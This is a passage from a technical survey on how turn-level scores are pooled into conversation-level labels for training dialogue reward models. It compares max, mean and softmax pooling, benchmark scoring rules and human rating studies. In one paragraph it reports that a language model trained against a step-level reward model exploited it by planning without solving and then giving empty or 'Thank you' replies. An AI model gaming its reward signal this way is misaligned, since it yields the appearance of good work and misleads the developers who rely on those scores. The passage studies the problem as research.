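The results were much worse when the turn ratings came from onlookers who had read the transcripts. Their average turn rating predicted the user's preferred conversation 66.5% of the time with equal weights and 68.0% with position weights. Their overall ratings were right about 65% to 69% of the time, depending on how much they had revised and discussed them. Onlookers' turn ratings were therefore about as informative as their overall ratings, and both were much less accurate than the user's own. The choice of rater made much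 more difference than the choice of weights.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) had outside evaluators label 400 conversations between people and four chatbots, then used the labels to predict the participants' own ratings of the conversations. Some evaluators rated each turn from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and consistency, and the study averaged these ratings over each conversation. Others marked whether each turn showed a specific behaviour, such as contradicting common knowledge or ignoring the user, and the study calculated the share of turns that did. Rating every turn took about 20 minutes per conversation, while rating the conversation as a whole took under three minutes.

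Both methods average over turns. To predict which of two conversations a participant had preferred, the study subtracted one conversation's average from the other's and fitted a logistic regression to the difference. This is essentially the preference loss described earlier, with the average as the pooling function. The shares of turns with specific behaviours generally predicted quality better than the corresponding average ratings. Common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors, while displays of factual knowledge predicted quality poorly. The type of fault therefore mattered as well as the number of faulty turns, and a single general quality score per turn may hide differences between types of fault.

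The study did not test the worst-turn rule, but its figures suggest a problem with it. Between 15% and 20% of the chatbots' replies contained an error of common sense. If conversations have 15 replies each, and every reply has an independent 15% chance of such an error, 91% of conversations will contain at least one. Nearly all conversations would then get the same score under a rule based only on whether such an error occurred, whereas the share of faulty replies would still differ between them. The same problem arises with any common fault in long conversations. The worst turn is more informative for better chatbots because they make fewer errors.

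Siro and colleagues report that the relevance of a single reply correlated with the overall impression at 0.56 on average, which corresponds to about 32% of the variance. Their regression on relevance explained 57%, presumably because it used all three replies together. If so, one reply predicted the overall impression considerably less well than three did, as one would expect if no single turn decides the rating. Four judgements about the conversation as a whole, such as whether the system understood the user, explained 82.5%, and adding the turn ratings raised this only to 84.4%. However, the same workers gave all of these ratings in one sitting, so a worker's general impression could have influenced every answer.

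*Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) makes the widest comparison of rules. It uses conversations about encyclopedia topics, each rated as a whole by users, and measures how often each rule matched the users' ratings on which conversation was better. Scoring by the best turn matched 54.1% of the time, compared with 53.3% for equal weights, 48.1% for the worst turn and 43.2% for a random score. The paper therefore suggests that scoring by the best turn might be a good choice for evaluating multi-turn conversations.

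A lead of 0.8 percentage points is weak support for that conclusion. The turn scores also came from METEOR, which automatically measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with a reference reply. A low METEOR score often means only that the reply was worded differently, and the worst-turn rule selects exactly those low scores. The comparison may therefore show that the minimum is sensitive to noisy turn scores, rather than that users overlook bad turns. A reward model's own scores are also noisy, especially early in training, so this sensitivity would be a problem for the minimum there too.

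### First impressions and endings

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) reviews psychological research on how people combine a series of impressions. The research predicts that people give extra weight to early items (the primacy effect) and to the latest items (the recency effect). The recency effect is stronger when people give their judgement immediately.

Studies of search and dialogue disagree on whether early or late turns matter more. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) cites user studies of web search in which recency affected satisfaction with the whole session, and a family of metrics that accounts for this. Siro and colleagues likewise found that a successful suggestion in the final turn had more weight than success in earlier turns, and 10.8% of the comments workers left to justify their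 ratings mentioned it. But Chu and colleagues got their best predictions by giving more weight to early turns.

The tasks may explain this better than the rating method does, since in both dialogue studies people rated the turns before the whole conversation. A conversation about films often ends when the user accepts a suggestion, so the last turn tends also to be the best, and a study of such conversations can hardly distinguish the two rules. When someone looks up information, the first reply often addresses the main question and later ones deal with details.

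The encyclopedia conversations don't clearly show whether earlier replies matter less than later ones. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* suggests that they may, because weights that increased over the conversation were significantly better than random scores and weights that decreased were not. But the two agreed with users almost equally often, 53.19% of the time for increasing weights and 53.15% for decreasing weights.

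The timing of the label probably matters too. *Does network quality matter?* notes that when people evaluate a service months or years later, they rely less on remembered moments and more on general knowledge of the service. Ratings from a pop-up at the end of a chat may therefore depend heavily on the last turn, while ratings from a yearly survey would not. Raters who compare two transcripts can scroll back to the beginning, which might also weaken the effect of the ending. None of these dialogue studies fitted the peak-and-end rule itself, so applying it to conversations relies on an analogy with other experiences.

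### How benchmarks combine turns

Benchmarks for multi-turn conversation must also choose how to pool turn scores, because they usually score individual replies and then report one number. In MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, GPT-4 scores each turn from 1 to 10, and the result is the mean over all turns, according to *GATEAU* (2024).

The pooling rule can change which model looks better. *Orca 2* (2023) reports MT-Bench scores for each turn. WizardLM-13B scored 7.14 on the first turn and 5.58 on the second, while Orca-2-13B scored 6.69 and 5.60. WizardLM leads by 6.36 to 6.15 when the two turns are averaged, but the models are practically level when only the last turn counts.

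Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MT-Bench-101*, use the lowest turn score instead. Their benchmark contains 1,388 dialogues with 4,208 turns across 13 tasks, such as recalling earlier details or standing by a correct answer when the user disputes it. GPT-4 again scores each reply from 1 to 10. They argue that using the lowest score matches human intuition, because "a single failed response can compromise the entire dialogue" when the turns are closely related.

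The test used 100 dialogues, and five experts rated each one as a whole. GPT-4's scores agreed with the experts 87% of the time when the lowest turn score set the dialogue's score, and 75% of the time when the average did. The experts agreed with one another 80% of the time. The 12-point gap is probably more than chance, and it is rare direct evidence that the worst turn can predict human judgements better than the average.

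The benchmark's design favours that result, though. The experts judged whether the replies met the requirements of the task, which is closer to checking for breaches than to rating how helpful a conversation was. Each dialogue tests one skill and has about three turns. The model answers each message after a fixed history of reference replies, not its own. If it makes a mistake in the second turn, the third turn continues as though it had given the reference reply, so the user never objects to the mistake and the model has no chance to repair it.

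One of the 13 tasks is about correcting a mistake, but the mistake is already in the fixed history and doesn't count against the model. GPT-4 averages 9.36 out of 10 on it, even though the benchmark takes the lowest score. The result of Bai and colleagues is therefore little evidence about conversations in which the assistant makes a mistake and then corrects it.

They also have a reason for using the minimum that is unrelated to how people judge conversations. In some tasks, models score higher in later turns because they pick up the style and format of the reference replies in the history. An average would reward this imitation. The minimum largely removes the benefit, because the lowest score tends to come from an early reply, written when there was little to imitate. This makes sense for a benchmark, but it doesn't justify using the minimum in a reward model that learns from real conversations.

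Another option is to score the conversation separately from its turns. *ConvBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, does this for three-turn conversations. Across 19 models, the score for the whole conversation was generally lower than the average of the three turn scores, by a mean of 0.44 in one set of results and 0.29 in another. This gap could arise if judges counted bad turns more heavily, or if they penalized faults that the turn scores leave out, such as losing track of an earlier instruction. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, concludes that evaluation needs criteria for both turns and whole conversations.

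### When labels mix several rules

Raters of the same conversation may also follow different rules. Suppose half of them judge the repaired train booking by its worst turn and give it 0.1, while the other half judge it by its last turn and give it 0.9. The average rating is 0.5, which no rater gave. A reward model trained with squared error is trained toward 0.5 because that loss is lowest at the average. On this conversation, the mixture of raters produces the same score as the peak-and-end rule, even though no rater used that rule.

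One can write such a mixture as

S = a × (average of all turns) + b × (worst turn) + c × (last turn)

where a, b and c are shares that add up to 1. An early system for rating conversations with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, used a similar combination. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) predicted 1,042 overall ratings from features of the last turn, statistics over all turns, and the average of the estimated turn ratings. This let the data determine how much the ending counted.

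How a project settles disagreements can also shift the shares. Chu and colleagues studied cases where two onlookers gave a conversation the same rating and a third differed by one grade. When the three discussed it, they moved towards the third person's rating more often if it was lower. Someone who has noticed a fault can point it out to others who may have missed it. Labels settled by discussion may therefore lean further towards the worst turn than labels settled by a vote.

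The task seems to matter at least as much. In the film conversations, users who got one good suggestion were usually satisfied, while in the short single-skill dialogues of MT-Bench-101, the worst reply's score predicted the experts' verdict better than the average score did. In information search, the plain average was hard to improve on. The studies also used different raters, instructions and turn scores, and none varied only the task, so the task may not explain all of the difference. Still, they don't support applying one rule to every helpfulness label. A general-purpose assistant handles film suggestions, trip bookings and fact-finding, so a data set of its ratings is likely to include labels that follow each of these rules.

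## Max pooling and its smoothed versions

Max pooling turns the standard assumption into a formula. It takes the highest harm probability of any turn as the probability that the conversation is harmful:

P = max(p₁, …, pₙ)

The bathroom conversation has harm probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, so max pooling gives P = 0.60. When the turn scores are qualities, the same rule becomes min pooling, S = min(q₁, …, qₙ), which gives 0.40 here.

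A small change in the third score changes P by the same amount, while a small change in any other score leaves P at 0.60. The derivative ∂P/∂pₜ is therefore 1 for the third turn and 0 for the other four. With the harmful label, the loss gradient is this derivative times −1/P, or −1.67, so training raises the score of the toxic mixture and has no direct effect on the others. If the reviewer had passed the conversation, the factor would have been 1/(1 − P), or 2.5, and training would have lowered only the third score.

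### Missed turns and wrong picks

Suppose the fourth turn is harmful too, because it explains how to scrub the grout but also advises the user to keep the window shut. It scores 0.10, below the third turn, so it receives no gradient. Once the third turn reaches 0.99, the loss is close to zero and further training on this conversation barely changes the model. The model can learn that the window advice is dangerous only from conversations in which such advice already has the highest score, or indirectly from similar text elsewhere. A model trained with max pooling therefore tends to identify one harmful turn per conversation and score any others too low.

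With max pooling, the model also learns slowly from harmless labels. Under the standard assumption, a harmless label means that all five turns are harmless, but max pooling uses it to correct only the highest score. It corrects the next-highest score only once that score becomes the highest.

Max pooling also causes problems at the start of training. McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, note that the first predictions are essentially random, so each update depends on one arbitrarily chosen instance. They describe max pooling as sensitive to initialization and generally unstable. Pinheiro and Collobert (2014), in *From Image-level to Pixel-level Labeling with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to label pixels from whole-image labels and found that training with the maximum took very long to converge. All pixels may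 begin with the same wrong score, and each step raises only one of them.

In the bathroom conversation, the goodbye might start with a score of 0.30 and the toxic mixture with 0.08. The harmful label would then raise the goodbye's score, putting it even further ahead the next time. Only harmless conversations with similar goodbyes could lower it.

### A good conversation with one slip

Min pooling has a different problem with helpfulness labels. Conversation A has turn qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, while every turn of conversation B has quality 0.5. Raters prefer A, which is excellent apart from one slip. The minimum is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so with correct turn scores the model predicts the wrong preference. Its loss is −log σ(0.2 − 0.5) = 0.85, higher than the 0.69 from guessing.

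To fit the preference, the model has to score A's slip above B's worst turn. Training raises the slip's score and lowers the score of one of B's turns by equal amounts until the slip scores higher. The slip might end up at 0.4 and one of B's replies at 0.3, although the slip is much worse. A's three good replies, which are the reason people preferred A, get no credit.

Other pairs may have the opposite effect, for example when two conversations are equally good except for a slip in one, so the final scores will be a compromise. But if raters often forgive a slip in an otherwise good conversation, min pooling will score slips too high and ordinary replies too low. The model will also learn little about what makes a reply excellent, since an excellent reply is rarely the worst turn of its conversation.

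### Spreading the credit

Smoothed versions of the maximum use a weighted average in which higher scores get more weight. Linear softmax uses the scores themselves as weights:

P = (p₁² + … + pₙ²) / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

For the bathroom conversation this gives 0.385/0.90, or 0.43. The quotient rule gives the derivative:

∂P/∂pₜ = (2pₜ − P) / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

The derivative of P with respect to a turn's score is positive only when that score is above half of P, which is 0.21 here. A harmful label therefore raises the third turn's score and lowers the other four, which neither the maximum nor the average can do. A harmless label has the opposite effect, lowering the third turn's score and raising the greeting's for a while. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, explain that this does no lasting damage because a harmless label moves every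 score towards half of P, and P itself keeps falling, so all the scores eventually approach zero.

The temperature-weighted softmax has an adjustable setting, the temperature α:

wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σₛ exp(pₛ/α)

P = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ

The pooled score P approaches the maximum turn score as the temperature α approaches zero, and the plain average as α grows. At a temperature of 1, the bathroom conversation gets 0.23, with 30% of the weight on the third turn. At 0.1, it gets 0.59, with 98% of the weight on that turn.

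Raising a turn's score affects P in two ways. It adds to the average directly, in proportion to the turn's weight, and it also shifts weight towards that turn:

∂P/∂pₜ = wₜ + wₜ(pₜ − P)/α

The second term is positive for turns that score above P and negative for turns that score below it. If a turn scores more than α below P, the whole derivative is negative, so training on a harmful label lowers that turn's score. This can't happen at a temperature of α = 1, because probabilities never differ by more than 1.

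The table gives ∂P/∂pₜ for the toxic mixture and the goodbye. The "good start" uses the scores above. In the "wrong start", the mixture scores 0.08, the goodbye 0.30 and the other three turns 0.05 each.

| Pooling function | P, good start | Mixture, good start | Goodbye, good start | Mixture, wrong start | Goodbye, wrong start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
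| Linear softmax | 0.43 | 0.86 | −0.36 | −0.07 | 0.76 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.09 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.20 |

After a good start, the negative values help because the harmful label lowers the goodbye's score. After a wrong start, they lower the score of the toxic mixture, which the maximum would have left unchanged. A smoothed maximum can therefore entrench an early mistake more than the maximum does. The softmax at temperature 1 avoids this, but it also raises the scores of harmless turns.

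The temperature must also suit the conversation's length. McFee and colleagues show that at a temperature of 1, no instance in a bag of n can have more than e/(e + n − 1) of the weight. That limit is 40% for five turns and 13% for twenty. If one turn of five is certainly harmful and the other four certainly aren't, the correct turn scores give P = 0.40. The conversation is labeled harmful, so the loss is 0.90, and the model can reduce it only by raising the scores of harmless turns. A single turn can have half the weight only if the temperature is at most 1/log(n − 1), which is 0.72 for five turns and 0.34 for twenty.

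Pinheiro and Collobert used another smooth version, log-sum-exp, which applies to scores sₜ of any size:

S = (1/r) log[ (exp(r s₁) + … + exp(r sₙ)) / n ]

Log-sum-exp is close to the maximum when r is high and close to the average when r is low. Its derivative with respect to sₜ is the softmax weight at temperature 1/r, which is always positive. A harmful label therefore never lowers a turn's score, whether or not that turn was harmful.

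Smoothing also helps with conversations A and B. A smoothed minimum gives more weight to lower qualities by using exp(−qₜ/α) in place of exp(pₜ/α). At a temperature of 0.1, A gets 0.20 and still ranks below B, which gets 0.50. At a temperature of 1, A gets 0.62 and ranks above B, with every turn score correct. The ranking changes at about 0.5. The smoothed minimum works at a temperature of 1 because it is close to an average, but on harm labels the same temperature would dilute the effect of a single dangerous turn. Linear softmax has no temperature to adjust. Applied to 1 − q, it gives A a quality of 0.39, which still ranks A below B.

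### Early tests on sounds and images

The best-known comparison of these functions is Wang and colleagues' study of sound detection. They used ten-second excerpts from YouTube videos, labeled with which of 17 vehicle and warning sounds they contained but not when the sounds occurred. A network estimated the probability of each sound ten times a second, and one of five pooling functions combined these estimates into a probability for the whole recording. They trained on 50,030 recordings and tested on 488 for which annotators had also marked when each sound started and stopped. The results below are percentages for detecting the sounds in one-second segments. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The error rate is the number of missed, falsely detected and misidentified sounds divided by the number present, so it can exceed 100%.

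| Pooling function | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 84.7 |
| Average | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 105.9 |
| Linear softmax | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 84.3 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 100.6 |
| Attention | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 102.5 |

As its gradient suggests, the maximum was right more often than the others when it reported a sound, but it missed almost three quarters of the segments where a sound was present. The average found far more of them but raised many false alarms. Linear softmax best balanced misses against false alarms, and Wang and colleagues recommended it. The average was the best of the five at predicting which sounds a recording contained, with an F1 of 50.0 against 45.3 for the maximum, but it had the worst error rate for locating them.

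Two details limit what a dialogue developer can take from this test. At a temperature of 1 and with 100 predictions per recording, no single prediction can have more than 2.7% of the softmax weight. The softmax was therefore almost an average, which explains why softmax and average pooling gave such similar results, and the test provides little evidence about lower temperatures. Wang and colleagues also tuned the detection thresholds for whole recordings and reused them for segments. A brief sound produces a low average over ten seconds, so the best threshold for recordings may be too low for segments, and this may have caused some of the false alarms from average pooling.

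The ranking was also less clear with more data. Wang and colleagues trained a larger network on over two million recordings with 527 kinds of sound and tested it on the same task. Linear softmax again had the lowest error rate, at 78.9%, but its F1 of 45.4 was now below average pooling's 46.8, and max pooling's F1 had improved to 42.2.

McFee and colleagues used a softmax temperature learned separately for each kind of sound, much as in the scam-call detector described earlier. On 10,000 synthetic street scenes, where the exact timing of every sound is known, max pooling had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.33, while average pooling had a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.75. The learned temperature gave an F1 of 0.50. Training on whole-clip labels had moved the pooling rule too far towards the maximum. Limiting each instance to at most half the weight raised the F1 to 0.53, close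 to the 0.55 of a model trained on exact timings.

In the street scenes, each sound lasts at most three of the ten seconds. McFee and colleagues also used the YouTube traffic recordings, where a sound typically fills at least 40% of the clip. There the softmax at temperature 1 located sounds best, with an F1 of 0.47, while the maximum's F1 fell to 0.25 because its recall was only 0.16. The sharper rules did better when positive instances were scarce. Harmful turns probably resemble the short sounds, since by the earlier estimate only about one turn in five of a flagged conversation is harmful. Conversations with a persistently abusive assistant would be closer to the traffic recordings.

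Pinheiro and Collobert found a larger advantage for smoothing in images. They trained a network on about 760,000 labeled photographs, then tested how well it identified the pixels belonging to the object. Across three editions of a standard benchmark, log-sum-exp with r = 5 classified 56% to 57% of pixels correctly, averaged over classes. Adding up the pixel scores gave 48% to 50%, and taking the maximum gave 44% to 46%.

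### The "Weakest Link" reward model

The model most similar to a dialogue reward model is the one Jia and colleagues built for reasoning in 2026. A language model reads a question and its solution once, from left to right. After each step, a small classifier estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. The temperature-weighted softmax pools these estimates, and the training loss compares the result with a single label for whether the final answer was wrong.

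They trained on 445,000 solutions to mathematics problems and tested on solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. Their F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions, where the model must identify that step, with accuracy on correct ones, where it must find no error. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 40.2, against 38.1 for the best competing method trained without human step labels. Their 3-billion-parameter model had a larger lead, 37.6 to 30.9. Localization was still poor. On the hardest set of problems, the larger model found the first error in only 11% of the faulty solutions.

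The best temperature varied widely, from 1.0 for this training set to 0.2 for a smaller one with human labels and 0.03 for a collection covering 14 fields, including law and psychology. A higher temperature improved results on hard problems, whose solutions contain many errors, and worsened them on easy ones. Jia and colleagues explain that spreading the credit helps the model find more of the errors but also makes it flag correct steps in faulty solutions as errors. They also note that outcome labels alone can't identify the best temperature for locating errors, so they used step labels to help choose it.

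A temperature of 1.0 is probably less suitable for dialogue. Jia and colleagues count every prefix from the first error onward as erroneous, so a faulty solution usually contains several positive instances. If the fifth of ten steps is wrong, six prefixes are positive, and correct scores give P = 0.80 at a temperature of 1. In a ten-turn conversation with one harmful turn, where each turn counts separately, correct scores give P = 0.23 at the same temperature.

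To compare pooling functions more cleanly, they built a set of 30,000 solutions, half of them faulty, and derived the labels from human judgements of the steps. They compared their softmax with averaging the scores, averaging the representations, and two methods with learned attention. The softmax at a temperature of 0.2 scored highest and came close to a model trained on the step labels themselves. Lower temperatures, which bring the softmax closer to the maximum, did worse. They did not include the plain maximum, which had collapsed to the final prefix in preliminary runs.

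Their training also uses an operation called stop-gradient, which leaves the calculation of P unchanged but treats the weights wₜ as fixed numbers when computing the gradient. This removes the second term of the derivative and leaves ∂P/∂pₜ = wₜ. After the wrong start in the bathroom conversation, at a temperature of 0.1, the derivative for the toxic mixture changes from −0.05 to 0.08. The harmful label now raises its score, though still much less than the goodbye's. With stop-gradient, the average F1 rose from 62.46 to 64.31, with gains of 0.2 to 3.1 points on all four sets of problems. The change is easy to implement, but it also prevents a harmful label from lowering the score of an innocent turn.

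### Harmless turns that break the theorem

The guarantee of correct labels that Jia and colleagues proved, described earlier, depends on how often harmless instances occur in harmful conversations. There must be a finite number M such that, for every set of harmless instances, the probability that a conversation is harmful and contains an instance from the set is at most M times the probability that a conversation is harmless and contains one.

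The proof requires a lower temperature when M is larger. For conversations of up to five turns, the temperature must be below about 0.29 if M is 1, below 0.14 if M is 10, and below 0.034 if M is 100. The proof never allows a temperature of ½ or more when conversations can have several turns. The main experiments succeeded with a temperature of 1.0, which the proof doesn't cover.

Greetings easily meet the condition. If half the conversations are harmful and nearly all begin with a greeting, the ratio is about 1. If 5.7% are harmful, as in the five-turn safety tests discussed earlier, the ratio is 0.06. Adding harmful conversations to balance a data set therefore raises the ratio for every harmless phrase.

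Harmless replies to hostile users are harder to score. If an assistant gives a harmless first reply to a known manipulation attempt, and nine out of ten such conversations later turn harmful, the ratio of harmful to harmless conversations for that reply is 9. Refusals may have similar ratios in data from adversarial testing, provided that some conversations contain refusals and no harm.

Turns that occur only after harm violate the condition, because no harmless conversation contains them and the ratio is therefore infinite. Examples are an apology for suggesting the toxic mixture, a warning not to follow the earlier advice, and a question about whether the user feels dizzy. Training with the smoothed maximum then pushes the model to score these turns as harmful. Suppose the turn suggesting the mixture scores 1 and the other four turns score 0. At a temperature of 1, raising the apology's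 score from 0 to 1 increases P from 0.40 to 0.64 and lowers the loss. With the plain maximum, P is 1 in both cases, so the mistake doesn't change the loss. If the turn scores were used as rewards, scoring the apology as harmful would discourage the assistant from retracting dangerous advice.

This problem is much more common when the model reads the context. If an instance consists of a reply and everything before it, any reply that follows a harmful one belongs to an instance that can occur only in harmful conversations. Even "You're welcome" then breaks the condition if the developer wants it to count as harmless. Jia and colleagues avoid the conflict by defining every prefix that contains an error as erroneous. A developer can therefore use their scores to find the first harmful turn, but not to tell which later turns are harmless.

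They also discuss reasoning in which a later step corrects an earlier mistake, as in the train booking with the corrected fare. They propose, but did not test, removing the retracted steps and scoring only the argument that remains, so that a successful correction lowers the estimated error. For helpfulness, this would mean scoring what the user can rely on after each turn. For harm labels, it would usually be wrong, because a retraction doesn't undo the breach.

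### Errors in the labels

A faulty solution sometimes reaches the right answer and is labeled "correct", much as a reviewer can miss a harmful turn. Jia and colleagues tested the effect of such labels by replacing some of the correct solutions in the set of 30,000 with faulty ones and keeping the label "correct". The average F1 was 64.31 with no replacements, 62.43 with 5% replaced, 62.42 with 10%, 62.81 with 15% and 61.95 with 20%. At 20%, about one in six faulty solutions had the wrong label.

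This small loss is encouraging because missed errors are a particular problem for rules close to the maximum. However, the test simulates missed errors but not false flags, which may be more common where harm is rare. A false flag pushes up the score of some harmless turn, and a sharper pooling function concentrates more of that push on a single turn.

### The minimum as a training signal

Developers who use a reward model to train another model must also choose how to combine its scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for mathematical reasoning. Its reward model learned from human labels on single steps, so it needed no pooling function in training. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. The paper replaces this sum with a minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's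 reward, and every later step gets zero. In practice, the researchers multiply each reward by a softmax weight that favours low rewards, at a temperature of 0.1, and leave the usual summing code unchanged.

With sums, training collapsed at step 25. The reward model gave high scores to steps that planned the solution and low scores to faulty attempts, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. The language model's average over five benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by step 80. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues report a best average of 49.3, but the five scores they list average 48.3, the same as for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right.

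Taking the minimum delayed exploitation of the reward model but didn't prevent it. At training step 270, the language model began to give empty answers or replies such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows. Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a short harmless reply is a safe choice. Adding checks of the final answer for a tenth of the problems prevented the failure and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

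The experiment compares the minimum with a sum but not with an average, which would also keep the total from growing with the number of steps. Part of the minimum's advantage may therefore come from limiting the size of the rewards. The zero return after the worst step matters more in dialogue than in mathematics. In the train booking, the turn qualities were 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The first two turns would get a return of 0.1 and the last two a return of zero, even though the last two correct the fare and book the right ticket. The assistant earns nothing extra for repairing its mistake well, as long as those two turns stay above 0.1.

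## Mean and sum pooling

Mean pooling is the collective assumption written as a formula. Every turn contributes equally, and the average of the turn scores predicts the conversation label:

P = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n

Turns can therefore compensate for one another. The harm probabilities in the bathroom conversation add up to 0.90, so mean pooling gives P = 0.18, whereas max pooling gives 0.60. If the assistant then gave five flawless replies with scores of zero, mean pooling would lower P to 0.09, although the toxic mixture would be as dangerous as before.

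Under mean pooling, ∂P/∂pₜ = 1/n for every turn, so each of the five turns gets a fifth of the credit throughout training. With the harmful label, the loss gradient is −1/0.18 × 0.2 = −1.11 for each turn, so training pushes up the greeting's probability as strongly as the toxic mixture's.

In practice, the mixture and the greeting don't move equally. A network usually produces a probability p by passing an unbounded score through the logistic function, whose slope is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.24 for the mixture, where p is 0.60, and about 0.05 for the greeting, where p is 0.05. The same gradient on p therefore changes the mixture's unbounded score about five times as much. This helps only if the harmful turn already has a middling probability.

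Mean pooling gives every turn equal credit, which protects against poor initial scores. When the goodbye starts with a score of 0.30 and the mixture with 0.08, max pooling trains only the goodbye, while mean pooling gives both the same gradient.

### One harmful turn among twenty

Suppose a conversation has 20 turns, one of them harmful, and the model correctly scores that turn 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.05. The reviewer marked the conversation harmful, so the loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. If the model scored every turn 0.5, the loss would be only 0.69.

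The harmful turn already scores 1 and can't go higher, so training can lower the loss only by raising the scores of the nineteen harmless turns. The loss falls to 1.93 if they all rise to 0.1, and to 0.64 if they all rise to 0.5.

Harmless conversations push these scores back down only weakly. At the correct scores, the harmful conversation pushes each innocent turn's score up with a strength of 1/P × 1/n = 20 × 1/20 = 1. A harmless conversation of the same length pushes each of its turns' scores down with a strength of only 1/20. An innocent phrase therefore keeps its correct score of zero only if it occurs in at least 20 harmless conversations for every harmful one, or at least n when conversations have n turns.

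Greetings and other common phrases may reach that ratio. If 5.7% of conversations are harmful, as in the five-turn safety tests described earlier, a greeting that opens every conversation occurs in 16.5 harmless conversations for each harmful one. That ratio is well above what five-turn conversations need but slightly below what 20-turn conversations need. In a balanced data set, the ratio is only 1. If half of all 20-turn conversations contain one harmful turn, and the other turns are the same ordinary phrases in both halves, the loss is lowest when every ordinary phrase scores 0.47.

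Phrases that occur mostly beside harm don't recover. For example, a refusal may appear in nine harmful conversations for every harmless one, as the reply to a manipulation attempt described earlier does. The upward pushes outweigh the downward ones at any realistic score, so the refusal's score ends up near 1. The apology for suggesting the toxic mixture occurs only after harm, so every conversation that contains it pushes its score up.

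A developer can reduce this problem by having the model learn two numbers, a and b, and predict P = σ(a × average + b) instead of treating the average as a probability. With a = 200 and b = −5, an average of 0.05 gives a harm probability of 0.99 and an average of zero gives 0.01, so the correct scores now fit both kinds of conversation. But one harmful turn among 200 gives an average of 0.005 and a prediction of only 0.02. Twenty slightly suspicious turns scored 0.05 each also get the same prediction as one harmful turn among nineteen innocent ones. All turns still get equal credit, so the change doesn't help the model find the harmful one.

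### Labels that really are averages

Suppose an auditor checks the same 20 replies for accuracy and reports that one was wrong. The label is now 0.05 instead of 1. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label, so the correct turn scores minimize the loss, and training has no need to raise the scores of the other 19 replies.

However, many sets of incorrect scores have the same average as the correct ones. The field of learning from label proportions studies when a model can still recover the individual labels. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of predicting how individuals voted in an election from the vote shares the government publishes for each area. The paper analyses the obvious method of choosing the classifier whose predictions best match the published shares.

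Their first result is that the number of bags sufficient to guarantee accurate predictions of the proportion grows only with the logarithm of bag size. At an error tolerance of 0.1, going from five to twenty instances per bag raises the main term of their bound by about a fifth.

A classifier that predicts proportions accurately can still mislabel individual instances. Yu and colleagues prove that if a share η of a bag's instances differ from the rest, a classifier that predicts the bag's proportion exactly must label at least 1 − 2η of its instances correctly. If one reply in 20 is inaccurate, this guarantees 90% accuracy, which a model could reach by missing the inaccurate reply and flagging a good one. If half the replies are inaccurate, the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero, so a model could mislabel every reply and still predict the proportion exactly.

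Better guarantees depend on how the bags were formed. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) describes sorting independent examples into bags at random and revealing only each bag's label proportion. In that case, matching the average prediction to the proportion is consistent, meaning that with enough data, and under mild conditions on the loss and the type of model, training finds the model that best predicts single labels.

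The squared error shows why. Let d be the prediction for one turn minus its true label. For a bag of n independent turns, the expected squared error of the average is

E[(average of d)²] = E[d²]/n + (1 − 1/n)(E[d])²

The first term is the error on single turns divided by n, and the second penalizes predictions that are too high or too low overall. The best predictor of single turns minimizes both, so a developer who can measure only the left-hand side is still training the model toward that predictor.

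Because the mean divides by n, longer bags carry less information about each turn. Busa-Fekete and colleagues derive a formula for how much knowing a bag's label proportion helps someone guess a single label when the text gives no clue. If half of all replies are inaccurate, guessing without the proportion is right 50% of the time. By their formula, knowing the proportion raises this to 69% for bags of five and 59% for bags of twenty.

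Turns in a real conversation aren't independent, so the result may not hold. Suppose the assistant apologizes immediately after every inaccurate reply. A model that flags the apology instead of the reply has an error of −1 on the reply and +1 on the apology. These errors cancel in every conversation, so the model matches every proportion but never finds an inaccurate reply. Yu and colleagues relax the condition somewhat by letting each bag have its own mix of instances, as long as the instances are independent within the bag. A conversation could then have a high error rate because its topic is difficult, but one error couldn't make the next turn more likely to be an apology.

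The bags also have to differ from one another. In a test on census data, Yu and colleagues predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 from the share of high earners in each group. Their method was wrong for 18.2% of people with 15 groups based on occupation, but for 24.0% with five groups based on race, because the race groups were too similar. A simple rule that gave everyone the majority label of their group was wrong for 24.3% in both cases. By analogy, an auditor's counts would be most useful if they covered conversations with very different topics and error rates.

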